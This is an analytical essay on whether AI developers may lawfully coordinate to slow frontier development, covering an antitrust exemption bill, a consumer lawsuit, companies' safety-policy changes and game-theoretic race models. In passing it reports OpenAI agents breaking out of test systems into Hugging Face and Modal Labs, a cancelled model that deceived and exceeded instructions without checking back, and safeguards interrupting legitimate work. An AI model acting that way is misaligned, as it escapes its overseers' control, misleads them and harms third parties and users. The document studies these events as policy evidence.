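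The bill's conditions focus far more on motive, and far less on results, than those in Article 101(3). The companies would not have to show that the restriction was necessary, that their customers received a fair share of the benefit or that any competition remained. The draft sets no limit on how long a restriction may last, and it exempts the notices from public disclosure, which makes it less open than Felstead's proposal. Its explicit ban on using the exemption to fix prices, divide up markets or organise boycotts covers only information sharing. For joint restraint, the draft relies on the exclusive-purpose test to catch a disguised cartel.

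Even honest companies could find that test hard to meet. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant only that a company could be careful without falling behind if its rivals were careful too, which is the first-mover argument. A plaintiff would say that protecting the company's commercial position was part of the purpose.

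*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies earlier in the year, in the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. The text of the Schiff and Banks bill published by Schiff's office still has blanks for its number and committee.

### The charge of digging a moat

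The first official reply came from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law together with the Justice Department. Three days after Amodei's essay appeared, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. In his view, such companies want barriers that protect them from new competitors. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

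The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect a company's position from its rivals. President Trump rejected calls for regulation and has described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

Ferguson has good reason to be suspicious, because a developer worried about its market share may support regulation just as readily as one worried about the public.

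Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies from competition depends on its design. If developers stopped at a fixed level of capability, companies further behind could catch up. If everyone had to limit their rate of progress, the leaders would stay ahead for as long as the limit lasted. Amodei's plan mentions limits on the rate of unchecked progress, so the charge that it would protect the leaders has some merit.

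In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he does not want the leading company to decide how fast everyone goes. His objection would apply to any pace Anthropic proposed, however sincerely, and it supports creating a public regulator more than it supports leaving the race alone.

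Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They want properly structured safety talks as a stopgap until Washington provides real leadership. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, also wants Congress to act. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she calls self-regulation by large technology companies a "proven failure". These critics and the administration oppose the companies for nearly opposite reasons, since Khan wants the binding rules that Trump rejects.

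The companies reply partly that they have already made sacrifices for caution. Amodei writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that it advocates regulation despite accusations of regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The record of what developers have in fact given up needs separate treatment. Altman's answer was to do without the exemption. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports that he said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress and that pacing does not mean stopping.

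This weakens the charge that the companies want special treatment. It also weakens the claim that they can't act without it, unless Altman had in mind something modest enough to need no agreement.

### The consumer lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this made subscriptions worth less. They seek to represent paying subscribers across the country. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs want triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

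The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the favourable responses from Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as acceptance. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

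The critics object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with a collective decision. They don't object to a company that slows down by itself or asks Congress for an exemption. They also don't claim that the safety concerns are invented, and the Professional Engineers ruling doesn't require them to.

The public statements probably do not amount to an agreement. American courts require facts that make an agreement plausible, and it is not enough that companies think or act alike. Amodei proposed coordination that he said would need government support, and nobody who replied named a date, a capability limit or a duration. The weeks of joint work are more promising for the plaintiffs because they involve direct contact between rivals. But the companies may have spent those weeks on shared safety tests, which would be much easier to defend. The plaintiffs would also have to show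 that the products improved more slowly than they otherwise would have.

The complaint also cites the request for a waiver as evidence. Amodei wrote that a waiver would be needed, and Congress had not granted one, so the plaintiffs argue that the companies knowingly took a legal risk. If courts accept this reasoning, a company that openly asks whether a plan is legal will be worse off than one that keeps quiet, even though European authorities have spent years encouraging firms to ask.

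### Guidance, an exemption or a law

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business association, asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors that agree to slow the introduction of new AI capabilities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would be useful.

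The Chamber published the answers anonymously and did not say how many people took each view. It offered only two options, one of which combined an exemption with guidance, so people who wanted guidance alone had to reject both or qualify their answer. The experts' reasons are more informative than their choices. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the Professional Engineers ruling arguably prevents the authorities from trading competition for safety, and feared that accepting one such aim would lead to accepting many others. A third wanted regulation in advance, believing the major developers had shown that their incentives do not protect the public.

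Antitrust authorities can provide guidance in several ways. The Justice Department and the FTC had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors until they withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so his suspicion of an exemption may not extend to guidance. By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. A company can also submit a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which gives the department's view of the plan. Developers would then at least have to write down what they want to do.

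But guidance mainly describes what the federal authorities intend. It would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing, and a court could disagree with it, so developers that fear triple damages have reason to prefer an exemption. Guidance, which the experts prefer, makes more sense for safety tests and shared warnings, which are probably legal already, than for a binding pause, which may be illegal per se.

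Felstead notes that a law ordering developers to stop at a given threshold would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. Such a law would also bind the rivals that a first mover fears, at least within the country. In November, Amodei proposed legislation with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and rules for pacing the frontier. He still considered a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. In August, the investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, defended rules of this general kind, replying that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

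## The record of AI companies holding back alone

The companies' case for slowing down together depends on what each would do alone. In the summer of 2026, Axios described a growing consensus among developers that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". Less than a month later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training, while Anthropic said that it saw no need to pause. OpenAI's pause shows that the claim is false if taken literally. It could still be true that a developer holds back alone only if doing so is brief or requires little sacrifice.

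### Four kinds of restraint

Safety research and monitoring require money and computing power, but the company can keep selling all its products. Safeguards that refuse some requests make the product less useful to some customers. A company that delays or limits a release loses sales, and one that stops training also risks delaying every later model. This ranking from least to most costly is rough, since a two-week pause in training may cost less than a year without a new product.

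The table gives the main examples. Astra is a line of OpenAI models that first went on sale in September 2026.

| Kind of restraint | Example | How long it lasted | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | OpenAI's wider monitoring of training and tests | Since summer 2026 | Computing power equal to about 20% of the monitored work |
| Refusals | Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons | Since May 2025 | Some requests, at a cost it called reasonable |
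| Limited release | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | From April 2026 | Wider sales of a very capable model |
| Delayed release | OpenAI's first Astra model | Several weeks | Earlier sales |
| Cancelled release | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, though a later model followed in November | A launch planned for October |
| Stopped training | OpenAI's latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Progress on those models |
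| Stopped training | OpenAI's largest planned run | More than two weeks, until 28 August | Progress on future versions of Astra |

The monitoring figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to investigators that use more resources. If the overhead is 20%, a company with a fixed supply of chips can do about a sixth less of the monitored work than it could without the checks. OpenAI accepted this overhead without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

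Anthropic's filters are part of a set of safeguards called ASL-3, which also protects its models against theft. Anthropic (2026) reports that it introduced these safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Some competitors later built similar filters. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. Anthropic credits its own example, though its rivals may have had other reasons. Either way, the first mover's disadvantage is brief if competitors soon follow.

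### Promises that depend on rivals

No developer paused after the 2023 open letter, but that is weak evidence of competitive pressure. The companies' written safety policies are more informative because they show how much a developer will promise voluntarily.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous and what safeguards they require. One clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly admit that it is relaxing them. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it.

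The clause drew criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported. The last condition is weaker than it seems. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a reckless rival's rated 2, OpenAI could lower its own to 3 and still be more protective. The condition on overall risk is stricter, but it becomes easier to meet once a dangerous system is already available to anyone. OpenAI's stated reason for the clause is that its own safeguards achieve less when a rival has none. This is the objection that acting alone would be futile, and the clause doesn't mention lost customers.

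Anthropic's policy had a similar clause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version, published in October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's promise to pause had therefore always been conditional, although many people took it to be binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

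### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed language describing its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues there, and again in its June essay, that a lone pause would favour the least careful developers. In the policy, it also argues that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

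An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Semafor also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently doubted that one company could slow down without regulation. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

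This is the best evidence from the AI industry for the first-mover argument, because a company known for caution withdrew a potentially expensive promise and gave competition as a reason. But Anthropic was acting on a forecast, since it wrote in the policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others continued, had "not yet arisen". It had not tried pausing, whereas Lidl had acted alone on its bananas and lost customers.

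Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic had found that its tests often could not determine whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It might also need security that no company could provide alone. It cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the highest standard of security for AI models was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Permission to make agreements with OpenAI and Google would not solve either problem.

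Williams and Freund mention another problem with the old policy. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A promise like this can make a company less honest about risk even if it has no rivals.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic made new ones that depend on its competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
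- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will at least match their protection, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor finds a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" is a demanding test, meaning roughly that a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields that matter for international security. The list also leaves out the case the first-mover argument is about, in which Anthropic is level with a careless rival. The company promises no delay in that case, although Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit.

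The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many people who follow the industry closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund were also negative at first, but came to think it was better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not carry out. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

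Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But six months later, OpenAI did what Anthropic had stopped promising to do.

### OpenAI's pause in training

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release.

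On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow Astra's development and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company had not said when it would resume, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

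OpenAI was holding back alone. Four days before the announcement of 18 August, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to keep going and no agreement to protect it if it stopped.

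The pause also partly honoured a promise in OpenAI's 2025 framework to halt development of any model at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not stop everything, because some Astra training already met the new security requirements. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, so the promise may change. But it had made the promise alone, and it acted on at least part of it even though doing so was expensive. OpenAI wrote that the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it did not give a sum.

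The pause is weaker evidence about what a developer would do to protect the public from a danger that the whole industry creates, because OpenAI had just learned that its own agents could break out of its systems. Similarly, a supermarket that finds rats in its storeroom will close the storeroom whatever its competitors do, but that is little evidence of whether it would stop selling ordinary chicken.

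The pause was also short. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted the large run on 28 August, although it was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. A loss of a few weeks is a poor guide to how much a company would lose from the six-month pause that the 2023 letter proposed.

OpenAI later argued for rules that would make others do the same. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman then proposed shared industry standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. A news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that they described the pause as competitively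 damaging and warned that a company holding back alone can lose ground. Their account is relevant because OpenAI was the one company that had tried holding back alone, but by then it was asking its rivals to accept common rules, which gave it a reason to emphasise the damage.

### Models that companies withheld or restricted

Anthropic disclosed on 7 April 2026 that its Claude Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It limited the release of the preview version instead of selling it to everyone. The revenue Anthropic lost by doing so depends on what else customers could buy. If no rival had a comparable model, Anthropic mainly postponed its sales. Under the first-mover argument, the loss would be larger once a competitor offered the same abilities without restrictions.

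OpenAI restricted Astra in a similar way. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI said it planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first, and to give other defenders access later.

Ordinary customers received a more cautious model too. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI launched the model even though it expected the safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend" at first, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

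The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a bigger sacrifice. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, planned for October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Gangwar (2026) explains in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI gave up a substantial improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help.

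But the company still had new models to sell. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale earlier that month, and two more GPT-6 models had followed the week before the cancellation. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only weeks for the next improvement.

The cancellation was also partly ordinary quality control. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files does not want the agent to deceive it or exceed its instructions. Withholding a model that does either benefits customers directly, just as holding back a car with faulty brakes does. Refusing to help with hacking is much closer to the case of higher-welfare chicken, and a better test of the first-mover argument, because it mostly protects strangers while the customer puts up with the interruptions.

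OpenAI has since indicated that the delays are not isolated. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

### Whether customers went elsewhere

Early signs after Astra's launch suggested that OpenAI's caution had not driven customers to Anthropic or Google while it was slowing down. By 11 September, people were using the model so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve computing capacity for existing ones, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

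A company that has to turn customers away has hardly lost its market. But most of those customers probably wanted a more capable model and put up with the safeguards, so their demand isn't evidence that customers reward caution. It also doesn't show how many sales OpenAI lost in August. A business with a yearly contract could not easily have left during a two-week pause.

The shortage of computing power also affects how much money a company loses by holding back. If OpenAI could not serve everyone who wanted its products, losing a few impatient customers would have cost it little, but the chips used for monitoring could have served paying subscribers. For a developer with spare capacity, monitoring would be cheap, but each lost customer would reduce revenue.

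Some buyers have good reason to pay for a careful model. A bank that lets an AI agent move money stands to lose money if the agent exceeds its authority, but it gains almost nothing when the model refuses to help a stranger design a pathogen. A survey that asked business customers whether they value "safety" would mix these two things and probably exaggerate what they would pay for either, as surveys about Fair Trade coffee did. Tech Brew also describes AI companies as competing fiercely for customers who are becoming more cost-conscious.

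OpenAI could use its own records to measure whether its safeguards drive customers away. It applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk. If it sorts accounts by a score, it could compare cancellation rates just above and just below the cut-off, where accounts should otherwise be very similar. It could also compare how customers respond to interruptions. A ChatGPT user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but when another company's software calls the model directly, the task stops. If interruptions drive customers away, those companies should cut back more than ChatGPT users after a false alarm.

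Market shares would be harder to interpret because OpenAI launched several new models within weeks of tightening its safeguards. Gains from better models could hide any share lost because of the restrictions.

### Other reasons for holding back

Some apparent cases of restraint should not be counted because they were not voluntary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials decided that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. Altman told staff that government vetting was "not our preferred long term model", according to Tech Brew.

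The suspension of Fable 5 could still be very useful to researchers because the government chose its timing. A company that chooses when to withdraw a model will tend to do so when it expects to lose little. Economists could compare what Anthropic's customers spent before, during and after the suspension with what similar customers of other developers spent. If many of Anthropic's customers left and stayed away, that would support the first-mover argument much more strongly than anything the companies have said. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 would complicate the comparison, because customers who wanted the most capable models had fewer alternatives than usual.

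Government pressure explains OpenAI's August pause less well, because the federal review process mainly concerns models about to be released, and OpenAI also stopped training. OpenAI may have hoped to avoid harsher intervention later, but it also had other reasons.

One reason was legal risk. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, and OpenAI's agents had also got into a second company, Modal Labs. A repeat would have been much harder to defend after such a clear warning. If the threat of lawsuits is enough to make a developer stop training, the law already encourages restraint without requiring rivals to agree on anything. An authority deciding whether a joint pause was indispensable would have to consider that.

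The risk of losing staff was another reason to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Its head of ethics, head of safety systems and chief futurist had all recently gone. Skilled researchers are scarce, so moving too fast puts a developer at a disadvantage if it loses them to a more careful rival. The planned share sale could make OpenAI more or less cautious, since investors want growth but may also fear another break-in.

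Altman's explanation was that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' capabilities outstripped its progress on safety. That may be sincere, and it doesn't rule out any of the other explanations. It matters more to the public whether the reasons for stopping last. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity is strongest just after an incident, and OpenAI stopped training within weeks of one. Freedman expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its models behave as intended.

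## Comparing AI race models with the sustainability models

OpenAI's brief pause cannot show what would happen if several developers held back together for a year. Researchers have modeled such cases mathematically since at least 2013. As in the models of green products, each rival gains by cutting corners. The AI models add a danger that grows as developers speed up and can ruin everyone, including them.

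### How the danger changes the game

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 10. They split it if both hold back or both race, and a developer that races alone wins all of it. Racing may cause a catastrophe. If it does, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses 90. The table gives average payoffs for two levels of catastrophe risk.

| Chance of catastrophe with one racer / with two | Each if both hold back | Lone racer | Its restrained rival | Each if both race |
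|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% / 4% | 5 | 8 | −1.8 | 1.2 |
| 10% / 12% | 5 | 0 | −9 | −6.4 |

At the lower risk, a lone racer has a 98% chance of gaining 10 and a 2% chance of losing 90, which averages 8. Racing gives a developer more than holding back, whether its rival holds back (8 against 5) or races (1.2 against −1.8). This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would do better if they both held back and got 5 each. At the higher risk, it becomes a coordination game, because each developer does best by matching its rival. If the rival races, racing loses 6.4 and holding back loses 9.

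The kind of agreement developers need therefore depends on the risk they perceive. If they think racing alone carries less than a 5% chance of catastrophe, each is tempted to break its word, so they need monitoring and penalties, which make the agreement resemble a cartel. Above 5%, each mainly needs to trust the other. At the higher risk in the table, a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 35% likely to do so, compared with 75% for the green firm in the earlier coordination game.

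Developers may disagree about the risk. If one believes the first row and the other believes the second, the less worried one will race, and the more worried one can foresee this, so it races too. An agreement therefore has to be strict enough to bind the least worried developer. Persuading that developer could work better than penalties, because convincing evidence of danger would turn the situation into a coordination game. That is a good reason to let developers share such evidence, and sharing it restricts competition far less than a joint limit on development would.

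The outcome also depends on how much danger a second racer adds. If a second racer raised the risk from 10% to 15%, each developer would do best to hold back whatever its rival did, and they wouldn't need an agreement. If it raised the risk from 2% to 8%, each developer would want to race alone but would give way to a rival that was certain to race, so the developers might compete to look reckless.

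Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name five factors that help developers cooperate. One is trust, and the other four correspond to columns of the table. Cooperation is easier when developers gain a lot by all being careful, lose little by being careful alone, gain little by being careless alone and lose a lot if everyone is careless. Greater danger helps with the last two, but it lowers the payoff for being careful alone from −1.8 to −9. A developer that sees greater danger may therefore be keener on an agreement but less willing to go first.

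### Races in which safety costs speed

Developers can also choose how careful to be. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, each team picks a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance that this AI causes a disaster is 1 − *s*. Capability varies at random between 0 and *μ*, so a high *μ* means that skill matters more than skimping. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, if a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *n* teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses

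*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

If *μ* is 1 and two teams are bitter enemies, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the risk is 80%. If two teams halve their enmity, they take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, all of which would draw a competition authority's attention.

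Making the technology itself safer can make a disaster more likely. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied two rival states that can deploy a technology in its most powerful form, deploy a weaker form that they understand better, or wait. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful form if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above that, the state that is behind may wait, and above about 20% the leader may too. Cutting the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% can therefore raise the overall risk of disaster.

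The same thing can happen in the illustration. Two developers that face the higher risk and trust each other will hold back, so there is no catastrophe. If safer technology moves them to the first row, both will race and the risk of catastrophe will be 4%.

Stafford and colleagues also found that a state that is behind cuts corners if enmity is high and it still has a realistic chance of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some support for this. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. A developer that pauses alone might therefore become more reckless when it tries to catch up.

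Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled developers that copy whatever has worked for others. In a short race where ignoring safety makes a developer *x* times as fast, the developers as a group do better by being careful once the chance of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/*x*, but careful behaviour spreads only once that chance exceeds 1 − 1/(3*x*). If *x* is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%.

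Between the two thresholds, regulation would make the developers better off. Han and colleagues warn that below 33% it could do harm by slowing progress that is worth the risk. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, so an authority that cares about the public should start to worry at a much lower risk.

### Restraint when rivals can watch each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to its rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. Two firms that start level with safety research can avoid all risk by advancing at the same rate as it does.

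If getting ahead of safety research carries a low risk, permanent pacing is impossible. At a moderate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At a high risk, pacing is stable but always racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always raced.

When the risk of disaster is low, both firms earn more if they both race than if they both slow down, because a disaster would cost them only their future profits. This case is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma. The public could lose far more, so it might want a slower pace even at a level of risk the firms would accept. Letting the firms cooperate would then achieve nothing, and only a law would slow them down.

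Pacing is stable whenever both firms earn at least as much from it as from racing together. If the risk is not too high, each firm can keep the other pacing by threatening to race permanently as soon as the other speeds up. Firms that can watch each other closely would not need a binding contract, which weakens the claim that joint restraint requires one. A green agreement can hold in the same way if firms notice cheating quickly.

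Developers are harder to monitor than supermarkets. An inspector can count the chickens in a shed, but a developer can work on a model for months before anyone outside knows about it. Fudenberg and Koh found that at a moderate risk, pacing can be sustained only if this delay is short enough, because a firm that cheats in secret builds a lead that its rival may never close. With the profit figures from one of their examples and a constant risk, raising that risk by just under 30% triples the longest delay at which pacing can be sustained.

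In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found that when stopping is irreversible, both firms may race until ruin is certain if monitoring is at or below a threshold. Their work supports Amodei's view that putting evaluators inside each company is the key step. It also suggests that evaluators who can see unreleased models might achieve much of what developers want an exemption for.

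Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, if *μ* is 2, two bitter enemies who know neither their own capability nor each other's take every precaution. The risk is 33% if each knows its own capability and 42% if each knows both, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on precautions. The two results are compatible because knowing a rival's position encourages haste when neither side can respond later but makes restraint possible when both can.

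*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that revealing rivals' capabilities can either raise or lower the risk. Evaluators could avoid part of this problem by reporting whether each developer has kept to the agreed pace, but not how capable its models are.

### What one developer can achieve alone

Anthropic has argued that a lone pause would achieve little. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated how little it would achieve under one set of assumptions. In Gan's model, three developers compete while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to outdoing human scientists in every field. Each decides how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. If they race, each devotes half and the advance takes 18 months. Under a common limit that maximised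 their joint payoff, it would take 69 months.

| Who holds back | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 75% |
| One developer, which almost stops its capability research | 57% |
| All three, for at most 12 extra months | 47% |
| All three, for as long as suits them jointly | 6% |

One developer's restraint thus achieves about 27% of what the same restraint by all three would. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose a strength of competition that would make the developers spend half their computing power on research. The results therefore show what would follow from a fierce race but are not evidence that one exists.

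Even the 27% depends heavily on the assumption that each developer contributes a third of the danger. If one developer nearly stopped and the other two didn't react, the risk would still fall to about 61%. It falls to 57% because the other two cut their own research from 50% to 35% of computing power. If the prize were less valuable, they might respond to a small cut by speeding up.

Fudenberg and Koh instead tie the danger to the most capable model in existence. If one of two equally advanced firms pauses, the danger stays the same while the other keeps racing. So a lone pause is futile if the danger comes only from the most capable model, but useful if any developer's model might cause the catastrophe. Higher-welfare chicken is clearly like the second case.

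In Gan's calculations, the risk also rises with the number of racing developers, from 53% with two to 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly found that splitting an industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita et al. conclude that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare.

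This seems to contradict Flammer's finding that American manufacturers became more responsible when tariff cuts exposed them to competition. But most of the improvement she measured benefited employees and customers, and companies have commercial reasons to please both. The AI models concern a danger that customers cannot avoid by switching to a more careful supplier. A merger would also be a drastic remedy, since it would end competition on price and quality as well as on speed.

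### Losing customers and losing the lead

When too few customers wanted Fairtrade bananas, Lidl could put the cheaper ones back on the shelf. A developer that pauses may find it harder to recover, because better models help developers build the next ones. Gan assumes that a developer one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with a one-in-three chance if all three are level. If leads last, the first-mover disadvantage is more serious in AI than in groceries.

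Joint restraint is also more attractive to participants when they are competing for a lead, because nobody's position changes if every developer slows down equally. Supermarkets that all switch to better chicken, by contrast, may still lose money because customers can buy less chicken.

The same feature makes an agreement between developers easier to abuse. Green agreements usually raise costs, so an authority can ask where the extra profit will come from, but a joint slowdown saves money on research. Suppose racing in the illustration cost each developer 2 and involved no danger. Both would earn 5 by holding back and 3 by racing, so they would sign the agreement just to save money. Their willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence of danger. An authority could require them to spend the savings on safety research, which would make the agreement much less attractive to developers that only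 wanted to cut costs.

### Harm that also strikes the developers

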